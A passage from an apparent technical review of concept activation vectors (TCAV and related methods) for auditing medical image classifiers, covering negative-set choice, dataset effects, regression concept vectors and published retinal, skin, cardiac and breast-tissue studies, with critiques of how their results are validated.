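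Each of the four vectors in the table is found by subtracting the mean of a different negative set. The last two columns give the sensitivities of two imaginary networks, one that responds only to haemorrhages and one that responds only to microaneurysms. The vectors are not scaled to length 1, which doesn't affect the signs of the sensitivities.

| Negative examples | Mean of the negatives | Resulting vector | Haemorrhage network | Microaneurysm network |
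|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random everyday pictures | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.9, 1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Healthy retinas | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.9, 1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Retinas with microaneurysms but no haemorrhages | (1, 1, 0) | (0, −0.1, 1) | 1 | −0.1 |
| Retinas without haemorrhages, 90% with microaneurysms | (1, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

With random pictures as the comparison images, the vector mostly contrasts a diseased retina with anything else, and with healthy retinas it contrasts disease with health. In both cases, the network that ignores haemorrhages has positive sensitivity to "haemorrhage" and would get a TCAV score of 1.

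Photographs with other lesions come closer to isolating the finding, but they can overcorrect for those lesions. In the third row, microaneurysms are slightly more common among the negatives than the positives, so the vector points slightly away from them. The microaneurysm network would get a score of 0, and an auditor would conclude that it counts haemorrhages as evidence against the grade. Only negatives that match the positives in everything except haemorrhages give the correct sensitivity of zero.

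The haemorrhage network has the same sensitivity in all four rows. A plausible result therefore doesn't show that the negatives were suitable. An auditor can run the test with several negative sets and check whether the score changes, as researchers did in a re-analysis of melanoma classifiers.

Matching is difficult in retinopathy because the findings define the grades. Eyes with only microaneurysms are all grade 1, so using them as negatives for haemorrhages means comparing grade 1 with grade 2, and a network could separate the two groups by anything that distinguishes mild from moderate disease. Eyes with hard exudates or cotton wool spots but no haemorrhages are also grade 2, so they make better negatives if the auditor can find enough of them.

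### What happens when the probe dataset changes

In a real network, changing the source of the images can change the vector almost completely. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that recognises 365 types of everyday scene. It applied the same explanation methods to the network twice, once with the 19,733 images in the ADE20k dataset and once with the 10,103 images in the Pascal dataset.

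For TCAV, they chose 32 concepts that occurred in more than 1% of the images, such as "ceiling" and "rock", and computed a CAV for each concept from each dataset. The CAVs were good detectors. Their average AUC was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher value to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.)

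However, the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and these pairs averaged about 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. In a sample of five concepts, the two "ceiling" vectors were the most similar, with a cosine of 0.27, while the cosine for the two "rock" vectors was just below 0.

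Both vectors can detect rocks because a space with hundreds of dimensions offers many ways to separate two sets of images. The vector the classifier finds depends on what else differs between the images with and without rocks. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two vectors differ because the datasets have different contents. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

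This comparison shows that a concept's name and a high detection accuracy aren't enough to identify the tested direction. It doesn't show that the TCAV scores would have reversed, because it compares only the vectors, and two perpendicular vectors can both raise the same logit.

The other methods in the study gave different explanations depending on the dataset. A regression that predicted the network's output from labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but by playthings and roads with Pascal. A method that labels individual neurons gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons examined when the dataset changed.

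Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. An auditor of a retinopathy network should therefore prefer photographs from similar cameras and a similar patient population, but often won't know what data the developer trained it on.

They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. Concepts often don't meet this condition. The median normalised average precision, a measure of detection quality, was 37.5% for the scene classes but only 7.6% for the concepts. For example, a bathroom was easier to recognise than the toilet, shower or bathtub that was supposed to explain it. If a network can recognise the class better than the concept, it probably has some other evidence for the class. It may also use the concept, so failing this test casts doubt on the explanation without disproving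 it.

Their last recommendation is to use no more than 32 concepts in one explanation. In an experiment with 125 people recruited online, participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when they had 8 to look for, but only 57% when they had 32. The nine retinal findings are well within the limit. However, the participants were looking for household objects, and specialists looking for lesions may do better or worse.

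### Findings that come in degrees

*Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) notes that many clinical concepts, such as the texture or shape of a structure, need a continuous scale. For example, a pathologist who grades breast cancer looks at how large and irregular the cell nuclei are. An auditor could divide the images into "large nuclei" and "small nuclei", but would have to choose a threshold, and images with nearly the same nuclear size could fall into different groups.

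In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the classifier with a regression. They wanted to know whether a network that detects tumour tissue in lymph nodes relies on the properties of nuclei that pathologists use. For each of 300 small images of breast tissue in which people had already outlined the nuclei, they measured the average area of the nuclei, two other aspects of their shape, and three aspects of their texture.

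Next, they ran the 300 images through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the measured value $c(x)$ from the activation $f_l(x)$:

$$c(x) = v_C \cdot f_l(x) + \text{error}$$

The fitted weights $v_C$ form the regression concept vector. For nuclear area, this vector points in the direction that increases the predicted area fastest. The rest of the method is the same as in TCAV, so a positive sensitivity means that the output rises as the activation moves towards those of images with larger nuclei.

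A follow-up, *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020), ran a simple check of the approach on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using the number of black pixels and the number of white pixels as two concepts. One number goes up exactly when the other goes down, so the two vectors should point in opposite directions, and they did. When the researchers assigned random values to the images instead, the regression could not predict them.

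With this method, the auditor doesn't have to choose a threshold or a set of negatives. But the finding must be measurable, and the measurement has to increase along a straight line in activation space. Other image features can also still affect the vector, as they can when the negatives are unsuitable. If the images with larger nuclei are also darker, the vector points partly towards darkness.

### A score for regression vectors

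Graziani and colleagues introduced a new score as well, called bidirectional relevance:

$$\mathrm{Br} = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains, so the score is small if the vector doesn't represent the measurement well. $\hat{\mu}$ is the mean of the sensitivities and $\hat{\sigma}$ is their standard deviation. A concept's score is large in magnitude if the concept changes the output in the same direction and by a similar amount in most images, and the sign gives the direction. The researchers then divide every score by the largest absolute score among the concepts tested, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1.

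The five sensitivities in the earlier worked example have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.456. With an $R^2$ of 0.6, Br would be about 0.32 before the final division. Unlike the TCAV score, Br depends on the size of each sensitivity. But dividing all the gradients by 100 would leave Br unchanged too, because the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

Br also breaks down at layers followed only by linear operations, where identical sensitivities make the standard deviation zero and the score infinite.

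The 2020 paper gives these results for the tumour network, whose accuracy was about 92%:

| Property of the nuclei | What it measures | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Average size | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | How much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment | How uniform the texture is | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation | How well one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's | 0.01 | −1 |

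Higher contrast pushed the network towards "tumour", while a more uniform or predictable texture pushed it away. The results in the 2018 paper were similar, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25 for contrast. The researchers point out that this fits the grading system, in which unusually dark-staining nuclei are a sign of abnormality. The −1 for correlation means only that correlation had the strongest effect of the concepts tested, and adding a stronger concept would have moved it closer to zero.

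The result for area is less clear. Pathologists give larger nuclei a higher grade, and the positive Br is consistent with this. But the TCAV score of 0.34 means that larger nuclei lowered the tumour output for about two thirds of the images. The two scores are compatible if a minority of images had large positive sensitivities. Still, whether the network appears to treat large nuclei as a sign of cancer depends on which score is used.

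The network did not reliably represent the two remaining shape measurements, eccentricity (how elongated the nuclei are) and the Euler number (pieces minus holes). Their $R^2$ was low and varied between runs. In the 2018 significance tests, their TCAV scores still came close to passing, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01, but their Br scores, which are multiplied by $R^2$, had p-values of 0.30 and 1.0. Multiplying by $R^2$ therefore seems to be a useful safeguard against vectors that represent nothing.

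Even for the other concepts, regressions on the full activations explained less than half of the variation at nearly every layer examined in 2020. The researchers then reduced each grid in a layer to its largest value, which gave the regression far fewer numbers to work with. This raised $R^2$ from 0.43–0.50 to 0.60–0.70 at the deepest layer they tested, but worsened the fit in some early layers. When they averaged each grid in the first layer instead, the regressions found no trace of the four concepts. The measurements also come from breast tissue, while the network classifies lymph node tissue, so the researchers have to assume that a direction learned on one means the same thing on the other.

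Choosing what to measure still takes expertise. The 2020 paper recommends starting from clinical guidelines or questions that experts ask, and keeping the concepts that software or people can measure in about 30 images or more. Its other medical example is retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the eyes of premature babies. Ophthalmologists and developers selected six measurements of how curved, twisted and wide the vessels are. The regressions worked better here, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.80, possibly because the network received only an outline of the vessels, so its input contained little except what the concepts describe.

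Regression could also help with diabetic retinopathy, where the difference between grades 2 and 3 can be the number of haemorrhages. Corbetta and colleagues use the proportion of pixels a lesion covers as a continuous value for their pasted images. This proportion is easy to compute, but one large haemorrhage can cover as much of the retina as twenty small ones, and the grading rules treat them differently.

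Another extension is designed for radiomics features, numerical descriptions of shape and texture that researchers extract from medical scans, often by the hundred. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes a score for these features called Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling, which was validated on mammograms. The score is meant to make results comparable between layers, since a gradient of a given length produces smaller sensitivities in a larger layer. For a random direction, the typical sensitivity is the length of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, so a layer with 100 times as many dimensions would show sensitivities about a tenth as large.

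### Defining a finding with a phrase

TextCAVs, which Nicolson and colleagues introduced in 2024, defines a concept from text and needs no example images. The user types a phrase such as "enlarged heart", and the method converts it into a direction in the diagnostic network's activation space.

It relies on a vision-language model, which developers train on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a matching text end up close together in the same space. The diagnostic network has a different activation space, so Nicolson and colleagues train two linear conversions: $h$, which goes from the vision-language model to the network, and $g$, which goes back. For every training image they have the features from both models, $I_V$ and $I_N$, and they adjust the conversions to make this error small:

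$$\lVert h(I_V) - I_N \rVert^2 + \lVert g(I_N) - I_V \rVert^2$$

The diagnostic network can't read text, so there is no correct answer for a converted phrase. Instead, the training also penalises phrases and images that change when they are converted to the other space and back. After that, the vector for any phrase $c$ is

$$v_c = h(\Psi(c))$$

where $\Psi(c)$ is the text's position in the vision-language model. Training the conversions takes many images but no concept labels, and each new phrase then takes almost no computation.

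Nicolson and colleagues tried this on MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They trained a network on about 369,000 images to recognise four conditions and normal X-rays. They then trained a second network on a deliberately biased version of the data. They removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung or part of one) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that all the remaining patients with atelectasis also had a device.

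On the ordinary test set, the biased network was somewhat worse at recognising atelectasis, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.73. On a test set with the same bias, its AUC was 0.81, so testing only on data from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers used 5,000 random sentences from the radiologists' reports as concepts. They ranked the sentences by how strongly each raised the logit for atelectasis and read the top 50. For the ordinary network, 28 of the 50 were related to atelectasis and 13 mentioned support devices. For the biased network, only 2 were related to atelectasis and 44 mentioned devices.

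The researchers found this large difference without collecting any pictures of tubes, but they had a second network for comparison. An auditor usually has only one, and while 44 out of 50 would be alarming by itself, 13 out of 50 is hard to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues list three possible reasons for unexpected sentences: the network may really respond to them, the conversion between the two models may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. They could not tell which applied.

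This method also assumes that the vision-language model and the conversion both preserve the phrase's clinical meaning. Converting the phrase into the classifier's representation and back can recover the original even when the vector represents the wrong concept. The method is probably more reliable for common expressions than for "venous beading", which few captions are likely to contain. An auditor can test whether the vector identifies images with the finding, but that again requires labelled images, though only a few.

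Some sentences from reports also mention several things at once. One of the top sentences for the ordinary network describes a catheter, a shrinking pleural effusion and atelectasis, so its high rank doesn't show which of the three the network responds to. Other sentences describe something a single image cannot show, such as "Heart size continues to be mildly enlarged", which compares the X-ray with an earlier one. Nicolson and colleagues suggest a list written by hand or a session with a radiologist as a next step.

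A phrase also has no negative examples. In the vision-language model, all sentences about chest X-rays probably share a component, which ends up in every concept vector. This component adds the same amount to every sensitivity, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it can change the sign. A positive sensitivity for "pleural effusion" may therefore reflect only the network's response to the shared component. Subtracting the vector of a neutral phrase such as "a chest X-ray" might fix this, but the choice of neutral phrase would also affect the result.

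The long list of sentences can also turn up concepts nobody thought to test. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues argue that defining concepts in advance biases an explanation towards what the user expects, and they let an algorithm find the concepts instead. Sentences from reports reduce this bias only partly, because they describe what radiologists considered worth writing down, which probably would not include a scanner's label in the corner of the image.

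## What has concept testing found in diagnostic networks?

Researchers have tested networks that read photographs of the retina and skin, MRI scans of the heart, and slides of breast tissue. They nearly always report that the network responds to the findings doctors would look for. Few such studies exist, however. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 409 studies that apply explanation methods to brain scans, and describes concept-based explanation as little explored in medical imaging.

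### The first test on retinal photographs

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a retinopathy network from 2017 and asked a doctor to comment on the results. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for findings that belong to that grade and low for a concept that doesn't help diagnose it.

The results for grade 1 were less clear. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a concept labelled HMA, which the paper describes only as "aneurysms". The label probably means haemorrhages and microaneurysms together, which graders often write as H/Ma. HMA was more common in grade 2 eyes than in grade 1 eyes, and Kim and colleagues connected this to the network often grading mild (grade 1) eyes as moderate (grade 2). The doctor said she would like to tell the network to put less emphasis on HMA for grade 1.

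The sign of the effect doesn't fit the fault, although this looks like a good example of an audit, in which a score points to a fault and an expert proposes a repair. A high score for grade 1 means that moving towards HMA *raises* the grade 1 logit in most mild eyes, which by itself makes grade 1 more likely. The network would over-grade these eyes only if the grade 2 logit rose even faster.

Suppose a step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit by 1 and the grade 2 logit by 3, so that it favours grade 2 by 2 points. If a developer followed the doctor's advice literally and reduced the grade 1 increase to 0, the step would favour grade 2 by 3 points and the over-grading would get worse. The doctor may have meant that the network should respond less to HMA overall in eyes with mild disease, which could help. Checking this would require the grade 2 logit's response on the same photographs, which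 the paper doesn't give.

The retinal scores are also relative, so a finding that lowers a logit can still score high if the alternatives lower it more. This matters most for grade 1, since every finding except microaneurysms should count against it. If the comparison included signs of advanced disease, HMA could score high for grade 1 even in a network that follows the grading scale perfectly.

Kim and colleagues show scores only for grades 1 and 4, as bars in a figure. They write that TCAV identified the correct concepts for "some" grades, so it is unclear how well it worked for grades 2 and 3.

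### Six findings in a later retinal network

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, tested diabetic retinopathy grades 1 to 4. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on four public collections containing 42,374 graded photographs in total. For the concepts, they used four collections in which experts had outlined the lesions. They used one collection, FGADR, for both training and concepts.

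The study tested six findings, with 45 images in each example set and 20 different negative sets per finding. It also balanced the other findings across the positive and negative sets, which should limit entanglement. Examples of advanced disease were scarce. Only FGADR marks intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) and neovascularisation, and only 49 of its photographs show neovascularisation, so the positive set used nearly all of them. Since most FGADR photographs were also training data, the network had almost certainly been trained on many of these examples.

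The activations came from the last dense block. In the standard DenseNet-121, only one ReLU lies between this block and the logit, which leaves little non-linearity but enough that scores can fall between 0 and 1. Memory limits restricted the test to 50 photographs per grade, so a single photograph changes a score by 0.02.

The table compares the findings that Storås and Sundgaard single out with what the international scale implies. (They call cotton wool spots "soft exudates".)

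| Grade | What a network that follows the scale should do | Findings with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms raise the logit and all other findings lower it | Microaneurysms |
| 2 | Haemorrhages, hard exudates and cotton wool spots raise it, neovascularisation lowers it | IRMA first, with cotton wool spots and microaneurysms also near the top |
| 3 | Prominent IRMA and numerous haemorrhages raise it, neovascularisation lowers it | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, cotton wool spots and IRMA |
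| 4 | Neovascularisation raises it | Neovascularisation, then hard exudates and haemorrhages |

The results for grades 1 and 4 were as expected. At grade 3, five of the six findings scored high, so only neovascularisation could have scored unexpectedly. More findings scored high as the disease got worse. This is reasonable, but it would also happen if every vector partly represented "diseased retina".

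At grade 2, IRMA ranked first, although it is mainly a sign of grade 3. Haemorrhages and hard exudates, which can move an eye from grade 1 to grade 2, were not among the top three. Storås and Sundgaard discuss the unexpected ranking of IRMA but not that of haemorrhages and hard exudates.

Their discussion also focuses on the order of the findings. The scale's clearest prediction is that in a grade 1 eye, the five findings other than microaneurysms should lower the logit. The order cannot test this, because microaneurysms could rank first whether the other five scored 0.1 or 0.8, and only the low scores would agree with the scale.

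### Two explanations that point in opposite directions

To explain the IRMA result, Storås and Sundgaard rechecked the photographs and found that several grade 2 images did contain IRMA. This is plausible, because the scale reserves grade 3 for *prominent* IRMA. They also found that the network graded several severe eyes as moderate, which they partly attribute to the high IRMA score. The sign of the score is consistent with this explanation, because if IRMA raises the grade 2 logit, a severe eye with IRMA could end up in grade 2, provided the grade 3 logit doesn't rise faster.

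In both this study and the earlier one, a finding from the next grade up scored unexpectedly high. Kim and colleagues used this to explain why the network graded eyes too high, while Storås and Sundgaard used it to explain why the network graded them too low. Each explanation could be true of its own network. But if a high score can be matched with either error, finding a matching error does little to confirm the explanation.

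The IRMA explanation could be checked with FGADR, which has grades for all its photographs and outlines of IRMA in 159 of them. If IRMA causes the under-grading, the severe eyes that the network graded as moderate should show IRMA more often than the severe eyes it graded correctly. The test set contains ten percent of FGADR, so it would include only about 16 photographs with IRMA, which might be too few for a clear answer.

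### Masking made no difference

Lesions cover only a small part of a retinal photograph, so Storås and Sundgaard repeated the analysis with example images masked to show only the area around the lesions. The results did not differ significantly, and the overall ranking stayed the same. They conclude that full photographs are good enough to define these concepts, which would save a lot of work.

They also caution that the masked and full versions of low-resolution photographs were nearly identical, so comparing them would show no difference even if the surroundings mattered a great deal. The network takes images of 620 by 620 pixels, and they kept an area of at least 520 by 520 pixels so that the masked images would not be much smaller. In a photograph 620 pixels wide, that is still 70% of the picture. A better test would use only high-resolution photographs, where the mask removes most of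 the retina.

### The comparison with bottleneck models

Storås and Sundgaard also trained two concept bottleneck models for comparison. One used all six findings, and the other left out IRMA and neovascularisation so that it could be trained on more collections. The table gives the accuracy and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each grade.

| Network | Combined test set: accuracy | Combined: balanced | FGADR test set: accuracy | FGADR: balanced |
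|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four findings | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six findings | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Six findings, corrected in all images | – | – | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Six findings, corrected only in misclassified images | – | – | 64.6% | 69.4% |

The 71.9% is only about four points better than a network would score by answering "grade 0" every time, because about 68% of the graded photographs show no retinopathy. Bottleneck models need images with labelled findings, and few exist, which partly explains their shortfall. The six-finding model was trained on FGADR alone, which contains only 101 healthy eyes, and it did very badly on the mostly healthy combined set.

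A bottleneck lets a doctor correct a finding and see how the grade changes. In one example, the model missed the neovascularisation in a grade 4 eye and classified the eye as grade 3. Correcting that finding also corrected the grade. Correcting the wrong findings in all misclassified images raised balanced accuracy from 56.0% to 69.4%.

However, this procedure cannot lower accuracy, because it is applied only to images that the model graded incorrectly. To use it, a clinician would have to know in advance which grades were wrong. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong findings throughout the test set, balanced accuracy rose only to 59.0%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%.

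Even with corrected findings, the model got many grades wrong. The corrections were extreme values taken from the training data, which may explain some of the errors. But six yes-or-no findings also leave out the number and spread of haemorrhages. High TCAV scores for the same six concepts would leave out this information too.

### Skin lesions

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tested whether a network uses the patterns that dermatologists look for under magnification. The network, an Inception v4 that a Brazilian laboratory had built for a 2017 competition, distinguishes melanoma, naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth).

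The researchers took their concepts from two collections of skin images, derm7pt and PH². They trained 20 CAVs per concept and compared the scores with those of 50 random CAVs. The derm7pt results matched textbook dermatology. A typical pigment network (a regular grid of brown lines), regular streaks and regular dots raised the logit for naevi. The irregular versions and blue-whitish veils, which are a strong sign of melanoma, lowered it. All these effects were reversed for melanoma.

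The melanoma results are the reverse of the naevus results and largely repeat the same information, because a network trained to distinguish between classes usually learns to raise one logit where it lowers another.

The choice of examples raises a bigger doubt. All the concept images showed either a naevus or a melanoma. If most of the images with a veil were melanomas and most of those without were naevi, the "veil" vector would point from naevus to melanoma, and its scores would look right even if the network ignored veils. Lucieri and colleagues balanced the number of examples with and without each concept but do not mention balancing the diagnoses.

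For seborrheic keratosis, most scores resembled those for melanoma. An atypical pigment network is a clue to melanoma, but it unexpectedly raised the logit for this harmless growth too. Lucieri and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found network-like structures in these growths, and they suggest that the classifier may treat these structures as atypical pigment networks. A vector pointing from naevus to melanoma could also produce this result if keratoses look less like naevi.

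PH² has only 200 images, and many of its concept classifiers were hardly better than the random ones. Lucieri and colleagues dropped concepts whose classifiers scored below 55% accuracy on held-out images, a lenient cut-off compared with the 90% that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues used for their main experiments. The remaining scores for naevi and melanoma again matched the textbooks.

### Heart scans

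Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019), in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, defined their concepts by measurements, so nobody had to label findings by eye. Their network detects coronary artery disease from outlines of the heart over one full beat, with an AUC of 0.78. For each measurement, they ranked 5,000 people with no diagnosis of the disease and used the 1,000 highest and the 1,000 lowest as the two sets of examples. Because nobody in either set had been diagnosed, the vectors could not simply separate diagnosed patients from everyone else, as the melanoma vectors might have done.

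| Concept | What it describes | Share with positive sensitivity | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | The left ventricle fills slowly | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate | It empties slowly | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction | It pumps out a small share of its blood | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| High variance of wall thickening | Its wall contracts unevenly | 63.4% | 0.016 |
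| Low atrial peak filling rate | The atrium adds little to the filling | 58.2% | 0.005 |

All five signs of poor heart health pushed the network towards predicting disease. The first three and the last come from the same curve of blood volume over time and probably tend to occur together, so the five results are not independent. The shares also cover all 500 people in the test set, only 70 of whom had the disease, whereas a TCAV score would cover only those 70.

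It is hard to tell whether 78.2% is high because Clough and colleagues report no random vectors for comparison. They note that an irrelevant measurement would have a sensitivity of zero on average, but a single random vector can easily be far from that average. If the gradients for different people point in similar directions, one random vector will have a positive sensitivity for almost everyone and another for almost no one.

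The study included a check that doesn't depend on medical expectations. The network is attached to a decoder, which turns its internal numbers back into an outline of the heart. Shifting those numbers along the vector for a low peak ejection rate visibly changed how the left ventricle contracted in the decoded images. If the vector had represented something else, the change could have appeared elsewhere or made no sense.

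This check probably works best for large structures. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) used concept vectors to alter chest X-rays with a similar encoder and decoder. The method worked well for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but less well for smaller abnormalities such as atelectasis. The study did not test a diagnostic network, but its result suggests that a microaneurysm would be hard to check this way.

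### Breast tissue

Pathologists normally need special stains to tell whether a breast tumour carries the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) or the protein HER2, which affect the choice of treatment. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to predict each marker from slides with ordinary stains.

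Breast pathologists helped choose six tissue concepts for their "known or likely associations" with the markers ER, PR and HER2. ER-positive predictions were associated with low-grade tumours, and ER-negative predictions with immune cells in the tumour. PR-positive predictions were associated with low-grade and lobular tumours, among other concepts, and PR-negative predictions with high-grade tumours. HER2-negative predictions were associated with low-grade and lobular tumours.

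Concept scores can evidently be plausible even when the predictor is unreliable. The HER2 results look as sensible as the others, since HER2-positive tumours tend to be high-grade, but the HER2 system performed poorly on whole slides, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.86 for ER (guessing gives 0.50). Its AUC was 0.81 for the small patches of tissue used in the TCAV analysis, but that figure includes the easier task of telling tumour from other tissue.

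The choice of layer is also a problem. Gamble and colleagues took the activations from the last layer before the fully connected part. In the standard Inception-v3, which their networks are based on, only averaging and a weighted sum follow this layer. If they kept this design and used the logits, each vector could only score 0 or 1, and the average scores would not measure the share of patches.

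Gamble and colleagues also used another method, sorting tissue patches into 25 clusters by appearance. Five pathologists described the clusters without knowing the networks' predictions. In mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus, the networks mostly predicted that ER and PR were absent, although other studies have found that these tumours usually have both. The researchers suggest that there were too few training examples or that the staining varied. TCAV could not have revealed the problem because mucus was not one of the six concepts tested. Choosing concepts for their known associations makes TCAV more likely to confirm what pathologists already believe than to find something new.

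### Imaging studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly used TCAV in the same way. *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage*, published in September 2026, reports values of +0.51 for visible bone or tendon, +0.44 for necrosis (dead tissue), +0.39 for redness and +0.31 for exudate. The plus signs suggest that these are not ordinary TCAV scores, since an ordinary score of 0.39 would mean that redness counts against the class in most images. All four concepts are recognised signs of a serious wound. The results table includes no irrelevant concept, such as a ruler or a dressing, for comparison. The researchers warn that their results show an association and don't prove that the network reasons like a clinician.

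A 2025 endoscopy study, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, calls its scores for polyps "expected" and its non-significant result for instruments "not surprising". Outside imaging, *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses the same approach, TCAV, to assess whether a model that reads heart tracings is consistent with concepts that doctors recognise.

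*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) instead checks whether several explanation methods agree. It uses AlexNet, a 2012 network design, and 40 test images from PH². For the concept-based comparison, it converts the results of another method, SHAP, into the concept space that TCAV uses. Both methods would therefore share any fault in a concept vector, so checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

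It is also unclear whether the older results apply to newer types of network. All the retinal, skin and breast results above come from convolutional networks. In the control experiments by Rahman, Islam and colleagues, TCAV did well on convolutional networks but failed on vision transformers.

### Agreement with guidelines as the measure of success

Nearly all of these studies compare the scores with medical knowledge and count agreement as a success. Lucieri and colleagues call their results "remarkably aligned with common diagnostic criteria", and Storås and Sundgaard find the agreement encouraging for clinical use.

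Comparing TCAV scores with the guidelines tests both whether TCAV measures the network correctly and whether the network follows the guidelines. Researchers accept both when the scores agree with the guidelines, but when the scores disagree, they still trust TCAV and look for a reason in the network, the images or the disease.

| Study | Unexpected result | Explanation given | A way to test the explanation |
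|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | HMA scores high for grade 1 | The network confuses grades 1 and 2 | Compare the responses of both logits on the same mild eyes |
| Storås and Sundgaard | IRMA comes first for grade 2 | Some grade 2 eyes contain IRMA | Remove those eyes from the training data, retrain the network and see whether the score falls |
| Lucieri and colleagues | Atypical pigment network raises the logit for keratosis | Keratoses can contain similar structures | Ask dermatologists to mark these structures, and see whether the marked images lie further along the vector |

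Each explanation is reasonable, and some may well be correct, but none of the studies reports a test of this kind. Explanations are also easy to find. Storås and Sundgaard left the missing haemorrhages at grade 2 unexplained, but the reason could be that many moderate eyes already have haemorrhages and more of them would point to grade 3. If haemorrhages had come first, the result could have been explained by its agreement with the guidelines.

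Agreement between TCAV scores and the guidelines is stronger evidence that TCAV works if the scores would be unlikely to agree otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scores match the guidelines 90% of the time if TCAV works, and 70% of the time if the vectors capture only the general severity of the disease. For someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely, a match should raise confidence in TCAV from 50% to about 56%. If the general-severity vectors would match only 10% of the time, a match should raise it to 90%. A result like the one for grade 3, where five of the six findings scored high, is probably closer to the first case.

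Innani and colleagues say an explanation has *causal validity* if changing the highlighted feature changes the network's prediction, and *causability* if it helps an expert form a clinically meaningful understanding. They judge causability partly by agreement with established clinical criteria, and note that a model can meet either standard without the other. The studies above mostly provide evidence of causability. A network that relied on a camera artifact would fail the causability standard even if TCAV described the network accurately.

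### Results that would count against the method

An experiment tests TCAV itself only if a failed prediction can't be blamed on the network. The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues and the control networks of Rahman, Islam and colleagues met this condition because the researchers had independent evidence of what the networks had learned. The failures on vision transformers therefore count against the method.

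Researchers could do something similar for retinopathy by using the Scottish and the international grading rules, which treat eyes with a few haemorrhages differently. They could train two networks on the same photographs, one with Scottish labels and one with international labels, and check that the networks grade such eyes differently. "Haemorrhage" should then score close to 0 for the lowest grade in the international network and clearly higher in the Scottish one. If the scores were the same, TCAV would have failed to detect a difference that the researchers had built into the networks.

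A network trained on randomly shuffled grades would be another good test, because it cannot have learned the guidelines. If its scores still ranked microaneurysms first for grade 1 and neovascularisation first for grade 4, the same ranking in a network trained on the correct grades would be very little evidence that it had learned them. This outcome is plausible, because Rahman, Islam and colleagues found large TCAV effects in a melanoma network with shuffled labels.

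Innani and colleagues also recommend testing irrelevant concepts as negative controls. In 2024, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues did this in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, using a network that detects abnormal brain-wave recordings. Epileptic discharges scored higher than neutral concepts such as the patient's sex. This result is better evidence than a list of relevant findings that all score high, because it could have turned out otherwise. But the researchers also suggest that TCAV can detect biases in the data, so they could have interpreted a high score for sex as a discovery about the network. A negative control works only if the researchers know that the network cannot be using the concept, for example because it is a random label that they assigned after training.

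The easiest improvement is for researchers to publish their predictions, and the number of misses they would accept, before they compute any scores. Six findings and four grades give 24 combinations, and the international scale implies a clear prediction for roughly half of them, including the five findings that should score low for grade 1.

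## Does the vector represent the finding it is named after?

A score for "haemorrhage" is informative only if the vector behind it represents haemorrhages. Researchers usually check this by measuring the concept classifier's accuracy on held-out images. But TCAV depends on the direction in which an activation moves when the finding appears, and a very accurate classifier can still get that direction wrong.

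### How a good detector can point the wrong way

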